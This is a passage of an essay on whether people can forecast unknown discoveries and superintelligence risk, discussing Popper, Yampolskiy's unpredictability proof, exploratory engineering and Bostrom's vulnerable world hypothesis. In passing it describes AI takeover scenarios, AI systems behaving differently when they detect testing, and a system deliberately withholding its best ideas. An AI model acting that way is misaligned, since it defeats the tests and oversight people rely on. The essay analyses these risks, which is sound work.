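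Todd found the largest errors in mathematics, which comes closest to a test of forecasting unknown discoveries. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas. The researchers could estimate a date without knowing the proofs, but they were still wrong by almost three decades. They also had an advantage over forecasters of undiscovered physical effects, because mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely.

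## Reasoning about risks whose mechanism is unknown

Karl Popper thought that no improvement in forecasting would ever let people predict new knowledge, because the obstacle is a logical one.

### Popper's argument and the invention of the wheel

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of history. In the preface, he argues that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.

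Few people dispute that knowledge affects history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

The claim that nobody can predict new knowledge needs more defence. Popper's short argument is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He also offered a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict all its own future results, because it would have to do the work that produces them ahead of time.

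Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. A teacher could correctly tell a class that they don't know the answers to the exam questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's sentence likewise doesn't show that anything is left to discover. The objection is sound, but it makes little practical difference because the history of science includes many unexpected discoveries.

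The formal proof covers only a predictor's own results. A superintelligence might be able to predict what human physicists will find in the next century, but it would probably have to find those things first.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, so the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel because he has just done so. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually incoherent".

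MacIntyre's example of the wheel works unusually well because having the idea is such a large part of inventing it. By contrast, Lilienfeld described a transistor two decades before anyone built a working one. A forecaster can also predict what an invention will do without saying how it will do it. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted that people would one day move heavy stones without dragging them, much as H. G. Wells predicted atomic bombs.

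Nor does the argument stop anyone from predicting that some discovery will come. Ballor makes this point, and AI Impacts' rate of about two large jumps per 100 trends in 20 years puts a rough number on it. If jumps occur independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%.

The same rate gives an average wait of ten years for the next jump. Both figures assume that the future will resemble the past.

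People can also know what an invention will not do. Raising a one-tonne stone by ten metres takes at least 98,000 joules. A Stone Age forecaster who knew the law of conservation of energy could have predicted that no invention would get around this limit, even without imagining carts or cranes.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

People can often predict what a more capable agent will achieve without knowing how. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Yudkowsky points out, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov and could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to play well.

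Chess players have a formula for this kind of confidence. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The Elo formula gives a chess player with a 400-point rating lead an expected score of 0.91 per game. A lead of 800 points, roughly the gap between the best programs and the best people, gives 0.99. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so it can predict results without any information about openings or tactics.

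Chess ratings come from the results of many games, but nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. People who expect the superintelligence to win are extrapolating from chess, the history of human conquest and what intelligence has done for our species, none of which closely matches such a contest.

In chess, both sides start with equal forces. A competent amateur with a king and queen can checkmate the best program if it has only a king. In a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with control of nearly all the world's factories, laboratories and soldiers. A great advantage in intelligence might outweigh this, but no rating system shows how large the advantage would have to be.

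A contest without fixed rules like those of chess is harder to predict. The cleverer side can lose through bad luck or missing information, but it may also have options that nobody thought of as moves. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

Deep Blue's programmers also knew what it would try to achieve, because they had written the goal into it. The developers of a modern AI system train it towards a goal but can't be sure what it has learned to pursue, so they may expect it to succeed without knowing what it will try to achieve.

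A surprising move does not prove that an AI system is more capable than people. Yudkowsky notes that a system could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to explore. Thompson's evolved circuit surprised people in this way without any general intelligence.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the observation about Deep Blue into a theorem. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" what an intelligent system will do to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof is that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any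 person, he concludes that no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument is weakest where it infers that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. A poor chess player could predict Deep Blue's moves by running a copy of it. AI developers do something similar when they test a model before releasing it. They learn how it behaves in the situations they test, but it may behave differently in other situations, or if it detects that it is being tested.

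People can also predict some of a stronger player's decisions without help. When only one move avoids checkmate, a beginner may see it as clearly as a grandmaster. The proof therefore shows at most that nobody can predict every decision without help, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance.

He suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how far an observation changes somebody's beliefs. If the observer gave an event a probability P and then learns for certain that it happened, the surprise in bits is

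log₂(1/P).

If a novice watching Deep Blue thinks 30 moves are equally likely, the move it plays carries 4.9 bits of surprise. If the novice is also 99 per cent sure that Deep Blue will win, a win carries only 0.014 bits.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though people can still make AI safer. The unpredictability proof doesn't support this conclusion, since engineers can make boilers safe without predicting the path of a single molecule. Under Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But programmers can still prove that many particular programs behave correctly. Whether anyone can do this for a superintelligence remains an open question.

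The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen thought that much remains predictable, in reply to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that superintelligence would make the future unknowable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Nielsen thought that people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Nielsen's suggestion is safer because Bostrom's prediction also assumes that a superintelligence would want to expand, which is plausible for many goals but not certain.

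### Exploratory engineering

Known physics can also show that something is possible long before anyone can build it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known since the 1980s for his work on molecular machines, calls this exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer designs a machine from well-understood physical principles, chooses parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, and leaves generous margins for error. If the design is sound, future technology will be able to do at least what that machine could do.

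An early example is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who showed in 1903 how a rocket could reach space. If a rocket has mass m₀ with its fuel and m₁ without it, and the exhaust leaves at speed v, the rocket can gain a speed of

Δv = v·ln(m₀/m₁).

Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air, so the rocket has to weigh about eight times as much with fuel as without. Building such a rocket is difficult but not absurd. The calculation doesn't require a detailed engine design, and Tsiolkovsky published the equation behind it in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite reached orbit.

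In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied the method to machines built with atomic precision. His designs included a computer that worked by sliding tiny rods, each a few atoms wide. He expected electronic computers of that size to be faster, but he chose rods because their motion was easier to calculate. This choice makes sense if the goal is to establish a reliable minimum for what computers could do, rather than to find the best possible computer.

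The method gives no upper limit. Tsiolkovsky's figures for chemical fuel did not rule out the ion engines that spacecraft now use, whose exhaust is several times faster. Upper limits have to come from physical laws, and the best achievable performance lies somewhere between those limits and the method's lower bound. On a 35°C day, existing air conditioners can remove about 5 units of heat per unit of work, while the thermodynamic limit is about 30. An undiscovered property of some material could raise efficiency to anywhere in that range without breaking a known fundamental law.

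The lower bound can be wrong too, if the designer has overlooked an effect. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines could not place atoms as Drexler's proposals required, because the machines' "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers and that living cells already build molecules with great precision. Even a sound design doesn't show how to make the first machine or how long that would take, so it is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do in its first year than about what it could do eventually.

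### Whether known science would be enough

Some people who worry about superintelligence think the argument over unknown laws is irrelevant. A catastrophe by known or unknown means is at least as probable as one by known means alone, so if known science is dangerous enough to justify their concern, the possibility of undiscovered physics can only add to the risk.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) thinks people could probably make their own ruin almost inevitable within decades even without superintelligence, for example through nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. A superintelligence that always obeyed people would still speed up research, and he sees no way to get only the benign results. Relativity and quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and computing, but also nuclear weapons.

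One objection is that people can prepare for known dangers. Governments monitor nuclear materials, and doctors watch for outbreaks. Such measures have worked well enough for civilisation to survive more than 80 years of nuclear weapons, though Nielsen thinks it narrowly escaped a large nuclear war. Known weapons also take equipment and time to make, so somebody may notice the work. An AI system that relied on people to run its power stations would have a reason not to kill them until it could replace them.

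Another objection is that killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people, which known science clearly allows. Anyone who believes an AI system could do this has to explain how it would deal with survivors in remote places or with governments that fought back. Supporters reply that a superintelligence would have many methods and could combine them. If ten independent methods each had a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 10 per cent. But the methods are unlikely to be independent, since one good safeguard, such as keeping the system away from laboratories, could block several of them.

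These objections make the argument from known science less certain, but the argument still doesn't depend on unknown laws. Unknown routes to disaster make up a larger share of the risk as people get better at blocking the known ones. If the known routes have a total probability of 20 per cent and the unknown ones add 1 per cent, the unknown routes are about a twentieth of the risk. If safeguards then reduce the known routes to 0.5 per cent, the unknown ones make up two-thirds of the remaining risk.

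### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In reality they require scarce materials and a large industrial effort, so only governments have built them. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that they turned out to be hard to make. He imagines a world in which physicists discover that almost anybody could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, and he thinks civilisation would have had great difficulty surviving the discovery.

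Before physicists studied how nuclei split, nobody could have known whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but none can be put back, and the urn may still hold one that destroys the civilisation that draws it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people become much better at preventing dangerous acts and cooperating across borders. He doesn't claim that this hypothesis is true, but he argues that nobody should be confident it is false.

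*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) takes the idea seriously, partly because the real atomic bomb would have seemed so unlikely beforehand. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief military adviser, predicted, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but his expertise was in chemical explosives, so it was of little use for judging a device that worked on a different principle.

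Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide once it is hot enough, and a fierce enough spark might set the whole desert alight. The danger would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they knew a good deal of chemistry, and by then anybody could start the fire. The example uses only known chemistry, so it shows that a world can be vulnerable without exotic physics. The vulnerability depends on local facts as well as on laws, since the same spark would be harmless on a planet with ordinary sand.

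No accident has yet set off such a weakness in the Earth. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable evidence against weaknesses that common chance events could trigger, but much weaker evidence against those that only something designed could trigger. A random search covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and an intelligent designer would not search at random. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins 100 amino acids long. If 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth, which is roughly what biologists estimate, and each had tried a million new proteins, they would have covered one part in 10⁸⁴ of them.

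Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists had a good reply, which was that cosmic rays had been causing collisions of at least that energy in the atmosphere for billions of years, far more of them than the collider would ever produce. The Earth's survival is slightly suspect as evidence, because nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed, so physicists also checked that cosmic rays had not destroyed other stars.

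The Friendly World Hypothesis, Nielsen's name for roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view, is that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment gives a good reason not to assume that nature is friendly, but it can't show how likely a vulnerable world is, because he made up the fact that creates the danger.

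### The complaint that nothing could refute the fear

Critics object that people can go on fearing unknown mechanisms whatever the evidence. If a sceptic shows that one route to disaster is blocked, the believer can reply that a superintelligence would find another, and that we should expect to be unable to name it.

In the best-known complaint of this kind, Popper (1962) describes Marxists who found confirmation of their theory on every page of the newspaper, including in what the paper left out. McDonough adds that when the revolution came first to Russia, which according to Marx was not ready for it, some Marxists credited Lenin's genius, although under their theory individuals did not drive history. A theory that its supporters can adjust to fit any outcome doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

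It is unfair to demand that someone name an unknown mechanism because, as MacIntyre argues, describing it in detail would make it known. Popper recognised that nobody can conclusively refute a claim that something exists somewhere. Security engineers, for example, assume that a large program contains flaws they haven't found, and no amount of testing can prove them wrong. People accept this assumption because engineers have found such flaws in nearly every large program they have examined closely.

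A record like this can even provide a number. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method, during their wartime work on codes, for estimating the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. It is about

n₁/N,

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If an industry has recorded 200 accidents, and ten causes have each occurred only once, the next accident has about a 5 per cent chance of having a new cause. An exaggerated fear of unknown causes would conflict with this estimate. The method doesn't work for superintelligence, because there are no past cases to count.

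When a danger has no track record, people need some other reason to take it more seriously than other unknown dangers. Otherwise the same argument would apply to a new dishwasher, which may also have faults that nobody knows about. Unlike a dishwasher, a superintelligence with harmful goals would deliberately search for unknown ways to cause harm, and probably do so better than the people trying to stop it. This answers the objection that the argument would justify any fear, but only for someone who already accepts that such a system is possible and might have harmful goals.

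The unknown also includes ways of avoiding disaster. Nielsen says that it is easy to confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. In the 1970s many people thought that population growth would end in catastrophe, but urbanisation, birth control and better farming largely removed the danger. An estimate of risk that includes undiscovered weapons should therefore include undiscovered defences too. The defences may not be enough to offset the weapons, because people had decades to deal with population growth and might have much less time to deal with a superintelligence.

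A reasonable believer has to accept that some evidence would lower the concern. In probability theory, if an observation E would make a hypothesis H more likely, then its absence must make H less likely, because

P(H) = P(H | E)·P(E) + P(H | not E)·P(not E).

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 30 per cent to the claim that advanced AI systems can readily find and use regularities unknown to people. A new system then takes a demanding altered-law test, which it would have an 80 per cent chance of passing if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. A pass should raise the person's estimate to 53 per cent, and a failure should lower it to 11 per cent. Someone who would become more worried after a pass and just as worried after a failure is making a mistake.

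The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence either way, since nobody has built a superintelligence. Its absence later could also be hard to interpret, because a warning about AI could look mistaken if it persuaded people to take precautions that prevented a catastrophe. McDonough points out that capitalists could likewise read Marx and make reforms that prevented the revolution he predicted.

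Researchers could look for more direct evidence by repeating the air conditioner blueprint experiment with an AI system. They would ask the system to design harmless devices, have experts record which designs they expected to fail, and build those. If they built 300 of these designs and all failed, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such designs would work. That should reduce concern about that system, particularly if it had been free to run its own experiments first. The researchers would need to repeat the test with each more capable system, and they would learn little from it about a system that deliberately withheld its best ideas.
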